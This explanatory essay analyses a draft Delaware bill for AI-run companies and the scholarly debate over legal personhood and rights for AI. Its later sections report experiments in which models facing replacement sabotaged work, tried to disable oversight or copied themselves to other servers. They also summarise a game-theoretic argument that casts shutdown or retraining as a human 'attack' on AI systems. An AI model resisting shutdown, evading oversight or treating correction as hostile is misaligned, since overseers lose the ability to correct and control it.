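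The manager must document "any action" it takes in a signed record. Read literally, this requires a signed record for each of the 2,000 steps the retailer's AI agent might take in a month, although a court might accept one per order. The sandbox rules require the participant to keep business records for at least two years after it leaves the trial, but the retailer would still need to keep its order entries for four years.

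### Who can start a lawsuit

Section 81-702 of the draft allows only the member to start and pursue a lawsuit in the AIC's name to enforce its rights. But Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the AIC can sue and be sued "at the agent's direction", and John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who led the drafting of the bill, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents might file and defend lawsuits.

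If a supplier delivers broken tables, the AI agent can reject them, demand a refund and prepare the evidence, but the retailer must decide whether to go to court. This restriction is sensible because a lawsuit can cost more than the tables, and a program could file hundreds of weak claims cheaply. The section doesn't cover defending a claim, so the AI agent could arguably instruct a lawyer when a supplier sues the AIC.

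### What the AI agent knew and intended

For cases that depend on what the AI agent knew or intended, section 81-103 provides two presumptions.

The first concerns knowledge. The law would presume that the AI agent and the AIC know any fact that the software "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. A supplier's email warning that a chair can collapse would clearly count. So might an old recall notice in the model's training data, even if the notice never came up while the software was placing the order.

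This goes further than the ordinary rule that treats a legal agent's knowledge as the principal's. It spares an injured customer from having to prove that a fact is stored in a neural network, but it could also treat a small company as knowing much of the internet. The word "presumed" probably lets the AIC offer contrary evidence, though proving that a model couldn't derive a fact would be very difficult.

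The second presumption would be that an AI agent intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably foresee. A supplier that cut its price because the agent invented a competitor's offer could use both presumptions to argue that the agent knew the offer was false and intended to get a lower price. The supplier would still have to show that it relied on the lie and lost money, and its claim would be against the AIC.

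Anyone other than the member is deemed to know whatever the AIC's public filings contain, including its statement of purpose. If the statement covers only furniture, a wine merchant who sells 200 bottles to the AIC can't easily claim that the AIC looked authorised to buy them.

### The capital test

An AIC is useful to a creditor only if it has money. Under section 81-102, it is "adequately capitalized" if it passes all five parts of a test:

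- it can continue as a going concern
- it has enough capital for the businesses it runs
- it can pay its debts as they fall due
- its total assets exceed its total liabilities, including contingent ones, plus a minimum capital amount
- its cash and cash equivalents are at least equal to that minimum

The draft lets the secretary of state set the minimum. Suppose she sets it at $50,000, and the retailer's AIC has assets of $180,000 and liabilities of $120,000. A supplier then brings a valid claim for $45,000 that adds nothing to the AIC's assets. The table applies the fourth part of the test to these figures.

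| | Before the claim | After the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Liabilities | $120,000 | $165,000 |
| Minimum capital | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Assets must exceed | $170,000 | $215,000 |
| Actual assets | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| Result | Passes by $10,000 | $35,000 short |

The retailer must add more than $35,000, because the assets must exceed the total, not just equal it. Its first contribution must be in cash or cash equivalents, such as short-term government bonds, but later ones may be in other property.

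An AIC with ample total assets can still fail the cash requirement. If $140,000 of its $180,000 in assets is furniture, it has only $40,000 in cash and needs $10,000 more, which it could get by selling some of the furniture. Money pledged to a lender doesn't count.

A disputed claim is harder to value. If the supplier has a 20% chance of winning $45,000, an accountant might count the claim as $9,000, which would bring the required total to $179,000 and leave the AIC $1,000 above it. If the accountant counts the full $45,000, the AIC falls short of the requirement. The draft includes contingent liabilities but doesn't explain how to value them, so the secretary's rules would need to.

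The draft sets no upper limit on the duty to add money. Under section 81-402, the member must contribute whatever keeps the AIC adequately capitalised, and section 81-403 lets a creditor enforce this duty on the AIC's behalf. If a court ordered the same AIC to pay $2 million for a serious injury, the member would seem to owe the AIC more than $1.99 million. But section 81-303 protects the member from liability for the AIC's debts, even indirectly "by way of contribution or otherwise", if the only ground is membership. A court would have to decide whether the duty to contribute is a separate obligation or whether this protection limits it.

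If the duty is unlimited, the retailer gains little protection from forming an AIC. If the liability shield overrides the duty, creditors could be left with only the minimum capital and whatever else the AIC owns. The draft should state the member's maximum contribution or say that there is no maximum.

### When the member loses the shield

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez summarise the exceptions as fraud, wilful violations of law and failure to capitalise the company. Under the draft, which is more detailed, losing one protection doesn't always make the member liable. In the table, the retailer's AIC has a statement of purpose that covers buying and selling furniture.

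| What happens | Is the retailer liable? |
|---|---|
| The AIC can't pay a supplier's invoice | Not merely because it is the member, though it may have to add capital |
| The AI agent tells a driver to leave tables on the pavement, someone trips, and the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time | Not merely because the AIC was its tool or its legal agent |
| The same accident happens while the AIC lacks enough capital | Possibly. The victim may now argue that the AIC was the retailer's tool or legal agent |
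| The retailer was itself careless in setting up the AI agent | Possibly, for its own conduct |
| The retailer uses the AIC to defraud suppliers | Yes |
| The retailer lets the AIC deal in wine | Yes, if it knew or should have known that this was outside the AIC's purpose |

The draft defines a "willful" violation more broadly than the word suggests, to include conduct that someone should have known was of a kind the law prohibits. A member who carelessly used the AIC to break the law could therefore lose the shield without realising the conduct was illegal.

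The date of the accident matters because the protection in the second row depends on the AIC's capital at that moment. An AI agent can change the balance sheet several times in an hour, and the AIC holds most of the evidence. The retailer would be wise to have its ordering system save a balance sheet every day and stop new orders when the margin gets small.

Even a member that has to pay for its own carelessness may get some of the money back. Section 81-704 requires the AIC to reimburse members for claims they face because of their membership, unless the claim arises from a breach of their fiduciary duties or of the limits on paying out profits. But an AIC that has just paid a large claim may have no money left to reimburse them.

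Insurance could cover part of the gap. The draft allows an AIC to buy insurance for liability connected with membership but doesn't require it. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes the AIC as arguably an entirely new challenge for directors' and officers' insurance. Such insurance normally protects the people who run a company, but software makes the decisions in an AIC.

### How an applicant enters the trial

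Chapter 81 allows a human to be the member of an AIC, but chapter 80 lets only entities organised under Delaware law apply to the sandbox. The retailer could therefore apply if it were a Delaware corporation, but its owner could not apply in her own name.

A committee of ten voting members decides on applications:

- the secretary of state, who chairs it
- the attorney general
- the chief justice of Delaware's Supreme Court
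- the chair of the AI Commission
- two lawyers and two people with experience in AI, all appointed by the governor
- two people appointed by the secretary of state

Four legislators attend without a vote. The secretary of state or someone she designates also administers the sandbox, and she sets the minimum capital for AICs. The chief justice's seat is awkward because disputes from the sandbox go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, and then on appeal to the Supreme Court, where he sits. He could send a designee, but the draft gives that person the same duties.

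Applicants must describe the risks to counterparties and to the public, explain how they would wind down the test, and prove that they and the AIC have enough capital. They must also swear that they can shut down the AI agent. The administrator has ten business days to review an application, and the committee must normally decide within 30 days of its filing. The committee can extend its deadline once by up to 30 days, or by up to 60 if the applicant agrees.

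Thirty days is short for examining an AI agent that may behave differently after its next update. The draft requires the operating agreement to summarise the AI agent's structure, abilities and training, and to stay accurate if those change, but it doesn't require an independent test of the software.

Applicants can also request exemptions from Delaware's laws, regulations and licensing rules. The agency that enforces a rule can veto an exemption from it, and criminal and consumer protection laws always apply. Neither Callahan nor another member of the AI committee could tell Spotlight Delaware which exemptions companies might want.

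An AIC may have any lawful purpose except banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz called the question fair but didn't believe a company would try it. The committee would probably refuse such an application, but the draft relies on the committee's judgment for every dangerous business other than banking.

### What counterparties learn

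During the trial, an AIC can test its business only with other entities. The retailer's AIC could buy from furniture makers and resell to the retailer, but it couldn't sell a sofa to a family. A shop open to the public, like the one Luna runs in San Francisco, couldn't be part of the trial. This limit protects consumers far better than a warning would, but it also means the trial would reveal little about how AICs treat them.

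Before dealing with a supplier, the AIC must disclose:

- the participant's name, contact details and registration number
- that the liability shields apply to the transaction
- that Delaware doesn't endorse the business
- when the test is due to end, and that it may end sooner
- how to complain to the administrator or the attorney general
- that the supplier, by going ahead, accepts the Court of Chancery as the only place to resolve disputes

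The list doesn't include the AIC's assets, its debts or the minimum capital. A supplier deciding whether to ship $45,000 of chairs on credit would learn that the retailer is shielded from liability, but not whether the AIC can pay. The committee can require more disclosures, and current capital would be the most useful addition. Until it requires that, a cautious supplier should ask for payment in advance or a guarantee from the retailer.

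People who have no contract with the AIC get no disclosure. Someone who trips over its tables on the pavement may learn of the liability shield only when she consults a lawyer, and she never had a chance to ask for a guarantee.

### Suspension, dissolution and expiry

The administrator could suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC to dissolve. She would need reasonable grounds to believe that the participant had broken or was about to break the law, or had gone beyond its approved test. She could also act against conduct that was "otherwise contrary to public policy". The participant could appeal to the committee, but the draft allows no further appeal and rules out review under Delaware's administrative procedure law.

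A creditor, the secretary of state or the attorney general could also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC. Grounds include inadequate capital, unlawful activity, business outside the stated purpose and 30 days without an AI agent. If an AIC has no AI agent, the member must appoint a new agent within 30 days and run the company in the meantime, so the retailer has a reason to keep an employee who knows how to order chairs.

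After dissolution, the member collects the AIC's assets, pays its creditors and keeps what remains. If the AIC sets a deadline for known creditors to submit claims, it must give them at least 120 days. For other claims, including those that arise later, the AIC can publish a notice that bars lawsuits after three years. None of these steps stops the software, so the retailer must do that separately.

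The draft's time limits would prevent participants who register late from completing a full-length test. A test can last up to 24 months. The sandbox must start within six months of enactment and lasts 30 months, and the act expires 36 months after it becomes law. If the governor signed the bill on 1 March 2027 and the sandbox opened on 1 September, the sandbox and the act would both end on 1 March 2030. Only participants registered by 1 March 2028 could complete a 24-month test.

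The committee's final report is due up to six months after the last test, which could be after the act has expired. At that point, creditors might still have claims against an AIC that is partway through its three-year notice period. The draft has no special rule for those creditors, although legislators could extend the act.

### Objections to the shield

David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability", according to WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*. Andrew Baker of the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the shield is too generous and its justification underdeveloped, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

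Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the aim is "to define where exactly liability lands", not to shield anyone from it. But Zeberkiewicz, her drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive for joining the sandbox is the chance to test an autonomous company with a liability shield. Both are partly right, because the draft identifies a company that people can sue and also protects the company's owner.

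The best comparison is with an ordinary Delaware LLC. The retailer could form one today, appoint an employee as manager and let the AI agent place the orders. Only the LLC would normally be liable for its debts, and the law would require no minimum capital, no warning to suppliers and no log of the AI agent's actions. Creditors might therefore be better off with an AIC.

But the AIC also protects its owner more than an LLC does. A court can disregard an LLC that its owner uses as a mere instrument, and can sometimes treat one company as another's legal agent. Section 81-303 blocks both arguments if the AIC had enough capital at the time. Baker's criticism is most persuasive here, because the victim of a large accident would lose both arguments even if the AIC's capital covered only a fraction of her injuries.

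Ann Lipton, a business law scholar, raises a different doubt, questioning whether the AIC would give owners the protection its drafters intend, as Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities*. The proposal's text supports her doubt, since the duty to add capital may be unlimited and members remain liable for their own conduct. Jenkins jokingly asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. The joke exaggerates what an AI agent that buys chairs could do, but only the committee's judgment would keep out more dangerous uses.

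Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia told WHYY that there is "no overarching regulatory plan" for dealing with the fallout from such companies. The draft does regulate them, with rules on admission, reports, suspension and dissolution, but it provides much less for compensation. It doesn't require liability insurance or create a fund for victims, and the only link between an AIC's minimum capital and the harm its business could cause is a general requirement that its capital be sufficient.

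### The case for a trial

Callahan argues that AI agents are already doing business and that nobody is clearly accountable when something goes wrong. He told the June meeting that Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to stock trading platforms. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach similarly argues that existing tort, contract and agency law can't close the accountability gap alone, because people first need ways to identify who is responsible, trace what caused the harm and make sure money is available.

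An AIC would help with all of these if the software's operator chose to form one. But Morgan Stanley and the furniture retailer are already easy to identify and sue. The harder cases involve anonymous operators, who have no reason to apply for a registration number and pay in capital.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez warn that unless American law carefully provides for such companies, the activity will move offshore and onto anonymous systems beyond the reach of courts. This may be true of some businesses that want limited liability and recognition from banks. It is less convincing for people who want to avoid courts, since they could escape the supervision that comes with an AIC by not forming one.

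Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that it would be "irresponsible" for the leading state for company formation to ignore the subject. His argument supports studying AI-run companies, and a small trial could produce evidence nobody has yet. But his argument doesn't show that the trial needs this shield. Delaware could, for instance, keep owners fully liable for injuries to strangers and limit only their liability for debts to suppliers who accepted the risk.

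### Secret records and the sponsors' interests

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise to test AI-run business "in daylight". Under section 8011, however, the records that applicants and participants submit would not be public records or subject to Delaware's freedom of information law. The state could share them with other agencies, federal and foreign regulators, auditors and grand juries.

The committee may publish interim reports, but it only has to report once, after the trial. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a competitor could learn a lot from an AIC's prices or software design. But that doesn't justify hiding why the administrator suspended a company, which the next supplier would want to know. The committee could publish the reasons for each suspension without revealing trade secrets.

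Outsiders also know little about the partnership behind the bill. Delaware's Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether it pays Norm Ai or what written agreements the two have. Patibanda-Sanchez promotes the AIC alongside Norm Ai's chief executive and would chair the committee, appoint two of its members and oversee the trial. That doesn't prove impropriety, but legislators should see the agreements before they vote.

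### Congress and the bill's status

On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, requesting documents about the AIC, including details of safety assessments and industry's involvement. According to TechSpot, he also warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Meyer's office told the press that it was reviewing the letter. In April, Meyer had answered "On it!" when the billionaire Mark Cuban called for a state to let people form companies with an AI agent and a stablecoin.

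Quinn reported on 19 November that the bill was still a draft that nobody had introduced in the General Assembly. WHYY expects legislators to consider it when they return in January 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax and fees, three-fifths of the members of each chamber must vote for it. The furniture retailer can't form an AIC yet. If it wants a separate company to buy its stock in the meantime, it will need an ordinary LLC with a person in charge.

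## Whether powers should come with rights

The furniture retailer's AI agent can bind the retailer to pay $4,500 for chairs, but it can't own a chair or sue the supplier. Delaware's draft bill would preserve this split by giving rights to a company and none to the AI agent that manages it. Some scholars want the law to keep powers and rights apart, while others think capable AI systems should be able to own property and go to court.

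The law already recognizes rights without powers, the reverse of what is proposed for AI agents. A newborn baby can own a house but can't sell it. Ecuador's constitution gives rights to nature, which can't enforce them, so it lets anyone in the country sue on nature's behalf. In 2011, private citizens used this rule to stop a road project that was damaging a watershed. Giving an AI agent powers without rights is therefore legally coherent, but it may still be unwise or unfair.

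### Personhood as a liability shield

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made a well-known case against legal personality for robots in 2017. They accept that a legislature could make software a legal person, because the law confers that status when doing so suits its purposes. They also treat legal personality as divisible, since companies, rivers and children have different sets of rights and duties. In their view, lawmakers should ask whether giving software each right or duty would serve the people the legal system exists to protect.

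They expect robot personhood to fail this test. People would create artificial persons to take the blame for risky activities, and a robot with nobody else to answer for it could injure someone and have no money to compensate them. A law could require the robot's maker to put money in an account, but the account could run out. Courts can also jail a human debtor or order an apology, and neither means much for a robot.

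Their main example is the International Tin Council, which a group of states created to control the tin market. The Council borrowed heavily and became insolvent when the price of tin collapsed. The lenders had contracts with the Council, not with the states, and the English courts found no rule that made the states pay. Courts can hold a company's owners liable for its debts, but they do so rarely and unpredictably.

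This is a strong argument against making an AI agent the only defendant, but it does not apply when the agent binds the retailer, because the retailer then has to pay. It supports the present arrangement, in which the party that benefits from the software is legally responsible for it.

### Partial legal capacity

In *Digital Personhood* (2018), the German legal scholar Gunther Teubner proposes a middle position, in which software would have a limited legal status that matches its role. An AI agent could make contracts on its own legal authority, but always on behalf of a principal. It would also count as a legal person for one purpose in liability law: its misbehaviour would itself be a breach of duty, and the company using it would have to pay.

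The second part would fill a gap, because vicarious liability doesn't clearly cover software. Under Teubner's rule, the passer-by who tripped over the retailer's pallet would not have to find a careless employee, whereas she still would under DeMott's account of the AI agent as a tool.

Software qualifies for Teubner's status when it pursues its own goals and makes decisions nobody can predict. This test is hard to apply because "own goals" is ambiguous. The retailer often can't predict which chairs its AI agent will choose, but the goal of keeping the shop stocked is the retailer's. The agent qualifies if "own goals" means only that the software works out its own steps, but not if it means interests separate from the retailer's.

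He also recognises that a single AI agent is sometimes the wrong unit. If a purchasing manager and an AI agent negotiate so closely that nobody can separate their contributions, he would make the human-machine association the party to the contract. For harm from many interconnected systems, he would have the law define a risk pool that pays out without anyone having to identify a culprit. Beckers and Teubner later argue in *Responsibility for algorithmic misconduct* for several liability regimes rather than one uniform rule or a separate rule for every sector.

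Existing law already makes the retailer responsible for most of its chair orders, so it doesn't need the proposal for those. The proposal matters more for injuries to strangers, but a legislature could get the same result by extending vicarious liability to software.

### Duties without personhood

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), they argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break the law even when a principal orders it. They worry about "AI henchmen", systems that obey their principals but not the law. Under their proposal, an AI agent would be a "legal actor", meaning it could break the law, without needing any rights.

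Suppose a retailer tells its AI agent to invent a competitor's offer of $38 a chair. Software that only follows instructions would send the lie. A law-following AI agent would refuse, as a human legal agent should.

Software can comply with a ban on fraud without owning anything, if its developer has trained it well. But it can't compensate a supplier without money, so a duty to pay compensation requires a right to own property. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal separates powers from rights because it relies mainly on how the software is designed and leaves compensation to people and companies.

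The weak point of giving AI agents legal duties without rights is enforcement. A fine can't penalize an agent that owns nothing, so the law would have to act on developers and users, for example by requiring evidence that an AI agent follows the law before anyone deploys it in a sensitive role. The duty would then partly belong to the developer, but placing it on the AI agent as well would still give courts a standard for judging the agent's conduct when no human knew what it was doing.

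### The argument for rights to contract, own and sue

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein think duties alone won't restrain a capable AI system. They argue for AI rights as a way to protect people. They are concerned about systems whose goals conflict with ours, that can reason about what we will do, and that are powerful enough to make a fight with humanity risky for both sides.

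They model this as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". Each player can either ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. Switching a system off or retraining it counts as a human attack. In each cell below, the first number is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans' payoff.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
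| AI systems ignore | 0; 5,000 | 3,000; 3,000 |

Humans and AI systems face a prisoner's dilemma. If humans attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AI systems, the AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Threats of punishment don't change this, because an AI system that already expects people to shut it down has nothing more to lose.

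One possible remedy is a right not to be deleted. Salib and Goldstein model it by replacing the human attack with exploitation, in which people make the AI systems work for them but face penalties for the worst treatment. If the systems obey, they get a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The systems now do better by obeying than by rebelling, which would give them 1,000, and humans do better by exploiting the systems than by leaving them alone, which would give humans 3,000.

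That peace is fragile. Suppose a successful attack on a passive opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, so there is less for the two sides to divide. The AI systems need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the systems to leaving them alone, so no division of 3,999 satisfies both. Humans also lose whatever such rights give the AI systems, so the systems have reason to doubt that people will keep honouring those rights.

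Trade is different because both sides gain. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing power it can use as it likes. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer values some goods at 6 and pays 3 for them, while the seller values them at only 1. Each side ends up with 3 instead of 1. Without courts, each would do better by taking what the other provides and giving nothing back. Enforceable contracts remove that temptation, and the two sides can trade again.

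After 1,667 such deals, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could get from a successful attack. The game then looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| AI systems trade | 0; 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Each side now does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, but it should still attack if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore want lawmakers to grant the rights early, to signal that people intend to cooperate. They include property rights, because a contract is worthless if an owner can seize the proceeds. They also include the right to sue for wrongs, because otherwise people could extract deals by threatening to destroy the AI system. They think political rights are probably unnecessary.

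### Testing the game

In the model, a payoff far in the future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more trades were needed, but if the discount is high enough, no number of trades is sufficient. Suppose both sides value next year's gains 5% less than this year's. A deal worth 3 every day, forever, is then worth about 21,300 today, far more than the 5,000 gained by attacking. The same deal once a week is worth only about 3,040, which is less than the gain from attacking. The payoffs are illustrative, so this doesn't refute the argument, but it means peace depends on frequent trade and patient players.

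People must also have something to sell to AI systems. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that even a party who is better at everything can gain from trade. An AI system might pay people to maintain its servers because its own time is worth more on other work. They accept that the argument fails if people can do nothing useful for the system, or if keeping people alive takes energy the system would otherwise use.

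Rights could also make a dangerous system stronger, since it could spend its earnings on weapons or on improving itself. Salib and Goldstein would forbid both and require AI systems to disclose how they use computing power. They point out that fines would work on an AI system with property to lose. This is their best argument against relying on duties alone, but fines deter only if regulators can detect violations by a system that may be smarter than they are.

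The argument barely applies to the furniture retailer's AI agent. If the agent's only goal is to keep the shop stocked, it has no use for a bonus or a bank account of its own.

An AI agent with no goals beyond its task might still resist a shutdown, because it can't finish the task once it is off. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which researchers told models that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models introduced subtle mistakes, tried to disable oversight, or tried to copy themselves to other servers. Property rights wouldn't solve this, because an agent that resists in order to finish ordering chairs gains nothing from a right to own them. The retailer is better protected by credentials it can cancel from outside the agent.

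The case for giving AI agents rights is stronger for future systems that pursue long-term aims of their own. Legislatures should decide whether to give those systems rights, and a retailer can delegate its chair orders to an AI agent without settling that question.

### The Roman slave's fund

Ancient Rome ran much of its economy through slaves who had powers but almost no rights. SCL's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008) describes slaves who worked as shopkeepers, bankers and estate managers although they could not own property, sue or be sued. The article compares them with software and discusses Roman law as a possible model for online commerce.

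The usual candidate for a precedent is the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master owned but let a slave manage and trade with. If a deal went wrong, the creditor could sue the master, who generally owed no more than the value of the fund minus what the slave owed the master. Suppose the fund held 10,000 sesterces and the slave owed his master 2,000. A wine merchant with a claim for 15,000 could recover only 8,000, unless the master had gained from the deal in some other way.

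The Italian legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has suggested a "digital peculium" for robots. Under his proposal, if the retailer's AI agent ordered $45,000 of chairs with only $10,000 in its account, the supplier could claim only that $10,000, and the retailer would no longer owe the other $35,000.

But Roman law didn't always limit a master's liability in this way. A master owed the full amount if he had authorised the particular deal, or if he had put a slave in charge of a shop and the deal fell within the scope of that appointment. The retailer has appointed its AI agent to buy stock, so under the closer Roman parallel the retailer would owe the full amount. A Roman master could restrict a shop manager's authority by posting a notice, but the jurist Ulpian required it to be legible, in an obvious place and in a language local people understood. The retailer does much the same when it tells suppliers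 about its $5,000 limit.

A digital peculium would also have practical problems that Rome handled differently or not at all. A supplier can't easily see how much is in the fund, and the owner may empty it. The Romans let creditors sue a master who withdrew money fraudulently. When a slave injured a stranger, the master could hand over the slave instead of paying damages, but handing over a program is worthless if the owner keeps a copy. Many slaves also hoped to buy their freedom, which gave them a reason to manage their funds carefully that an AI agent doesn't have.

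The more basic worry about the Roman model is moral. Roman law made the abilities of enslaved people useful to their masters while denying them control over their own lives, and the system's success in trade doesn't justify that. Comparing AI systems with slaves makes light of what happened to people if the systems have no interests, and is a reason to reject the model if they do. A legislature that wants a capped fund can borrow the idea from company law, which raises the same worries about unpaid creditors without relying on slavery as a precedent.

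### If an AI system had interests of its own

If things could go well or badly for the retailer's AI agent, perhaps because it could suffer, then on this view the arrangement would wrong it. The retailer would take the agent's work without paying it and delete it when a better model appeared, and the agent could neither refuse nor complain.

The wrong to an AI agent with interests would come from its lack of protection, not from its power to order chairs. The sister who holds a power of attorney may also gain nothing from it, but unlike the agent, she can decline the appointment or resign, and she has rights of her own in the rest of her life.

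One reply is that nobody has shown that AI systems have interests. There is no agreed test for this. As Salib and Goldstein explain, some philosophers think consciousness is enough for moral status, while others also require the ability to feel pleasure or pain. Some scientific theories attribute consciousness to how information flows, and others to living brains or bodies. This uncertainty is a good reason not to base commercial law on a guess, but it doesn't prove that AI systems have no interests.

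Bryson, Diamantis and Grant reply that developers don't have to build such systems, and that lawmakers could ban them or keep them out of commercial products. This is sensible advice for a purchasing system, which doesn't need to be able to suffer in order to buy chairs, but it doesn't help a system that can suffer if somebody has already built it, deliberately or by accident.

Salib and Goldstein would set aside moral status when deciding which rights to grant. They doubt that people will make large sacrifices for machines, given how people treat animals on factory farms. They also argue that rights to contract and own property would benefit AI systems with interests, because those systems could then choose what is good for them.

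This only partly answers the objection. An AI system could suffer without threatening people, and an argument from human safety gives little reason to help it. Salib and Goldstein also think people could override the rights if AI systems did something frightening, and that overriding them would have lower moral stakes because they exist for human safety. The rights would therefore be weak protection for a system that deserves them. A strategic system would also have some reason to doubt the promise that the game depends on.

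If an AI system could suffer, banning the treatment that harms it would be a more direct remedy. Laws against cruelty protect animals without letting them own property or sign contracts. The moral objection is therefore a reason for some rights, but not necessarily for those that Salib and Goldstein propose. Taking away the AI agent's power to buy chairs would not make it better off.

### What lawmakers have done

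In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots, under which the most sophisticated ones might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution was not binding and listed this as one option among several. It was also vague about where an electronic person would get the money to pay.

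In April 2018, more than 150 experts signed an open letter to the European Commission opposing legal personality for robots. The Commission did not adopt the idea in the AI strategy it published that month, and in October 2020 the European Parliament itself recommended that new liability rules start from the position that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU has since placed its main duties on companies, through the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive.

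Some American states have prohibited AI personhood in advance. Idaho was the first, with a law that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, "environmental elements", nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. Its sponsor feared that a loose understanding of legal personhood would allow such things to count as persons. In 2024, Utah barred its governmental bodies from granting or recognising personhood for a longer list that also includes AI. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 went further and would have barred AI systems from owning property or running companies.

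*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a California Law Review study based on legislative records and interviews with state representatives, found that these legislators used genetics as their test for personhood. They had developed this view in laws that recognise embryos as people and applied it to AI, mostly without thinking about purchasing software.

Idaho's law denies AI legal personhood but does not address delegated powers. A furniture retailer in Boise can still let an AI agent order chairs, because the resulting rights and duties belong to the retailer. The law could matter if a supplier asked an Idaho court to treat the software as a legal agent, since the usual definition of an agent requires a person. The court could still hold the retailer to the order by treating the software as the retailer's tool.

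The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, raised legal personality for AI systems in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (July 2025). It described this as a possible, if radical, response to cases in which an AI system causes harm and no person is liable, but noted the danger that developers would use such a system to shield themselves from liability. The Commission made no recommendations and suggested that current systems might not be advanced enough to justify the change.

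### Whether powers turn into rights

People who oppose any legal status for AI often point to corporations, which began with limited privileges and now have many of the constitutional rights of human beings. The US Supreme Court extended these rights over two centuries, although not in a straight line:

| Year | Case | Result for corporations |
|---|---|---|
| 1819 | *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* | A state could not rewrite a college's charter, because the Constitution protected it as a contract |
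| 1886 | *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* | The published report recorded the judges' view that equal protection covers corporations |
| 1906 | *Hale v. Henkel* | No right to refuse to incriminate themselves, but some protection against unreasonable searches |
| 1978 | *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* | A state could not stop companies from spending money to influence a referendum |
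| 2010 | *Citizens United v. FEC* | Congress could not ban independent corporate spending on elections |
| 2014 | *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* | Some closely held companies could claim religious freedom under a federal statute |

This history shows that a few rights can grow into many. It is weaker evidence that powers turn into rights, because corporations could own property and go to court from the start. They had money to hire lawyers, and their owners gained from every victory. The retailer's AI agent has no property and can't go to court, so it can't begin the same process.

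A better comparison is the wife in *Drew v Nunn*, who could buy goods on her husband's credit. English wives had long had this power, while the common law gave husbands control of most of their wives' money and belongings. Parliament gave wives the right to own property, most fully in 1882, after women had campaigned for it; the right did not develop from their power to buy on credit. They had a just claim to it as human beings, whether or not they had ever used that power.

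Roman slavery gives some support to the opposite view. Roman law treated a slave as both a thing and a person, and Bersani, in *Persona, Homo, Res*, quotes a description of an "embryo" of legal personality that grew over the centuries. But he connects it with the slave's humanity, which software lacks. Even so, courts that deal every day with contracts made by an AI agent may find it more natural to treat the agent as a party.

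Whether legal powers lead to further rights could depend on the form of legal status AI systems receive. Writing on Oxford Law Blogs (2019), the legal scholar Jan-Erik Schirmer warns of a "humanization trap", in which calling software a legal person means somebody has to explain why it lacks worker protection or constitutional rights. He recommends the German concept of partial legal capacity, which gives its holder only specified legal abilities. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, similarly argue that later choices depend on the prevailing theory of personhood. If lawyers see personhood as a single status, admitting AI systems for one purpose makes it harder to exclude them for others, whereas seeing it as a cluster of separate rights and duties lets lawyers grant some without the rest.

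Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that rights for AI systems could be hard to withdraw once society has adapted to them, though they consider the risk small. A legislature that only wants AI agents to place orders can avoid this risk by naming the powers it grants and leaving ownership and lawsuits with the principal. The strongest pressure to grant rights as well will probably come from businesses, because a fund that belongs to the software would protect the software's owner from creditors.
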